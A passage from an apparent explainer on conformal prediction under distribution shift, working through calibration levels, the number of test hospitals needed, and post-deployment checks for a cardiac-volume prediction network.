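The range of shifts can also be defined mathematically. Suppose a developer promises 90% coverage for every shift with δ of at most 5%. By the simpler argument above, calibrating the intervals at 95% on the old data is enough. With normal errors, this makes them 19% longer than 90% intervals. To allow for δ = 9%, the developer would have to calibrate at 99%, which makes them 57% longer than 90% intervals, and for δ = 10% they would have to be infinite. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* cites earlier work by Cauchois and colleagues that takes a similar approach, with a different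 measure of distance between the old and new data.

The number of test hospitals matters as much as the number of patients. Suppose a developer picks hospitals at random from the declared range and the network passes at all of them. Even if each verdict is correct, after five passes the developer can be 95% confident only that the network would pass at 55% or more of the hospitals in the range. Twenty passes raise that figure to 86%, and it takes 59 to reach 95%. The 2023 benchmark's six real datasets each test a single shift, so even a perfect result there would be weak evidence of how a network would perform at a new hospital.

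A hospital that adopts the network should therefore keep testing it. If cardiologists measure the true volume for about 100 randomly chosen patients, they have a 90% chance of detecting a fall in coverage to 80%. Lawal and colleagues suggest an even simpler warning sign, prediction errors larger than those found during validation. Both checks require some true values from the new setting.
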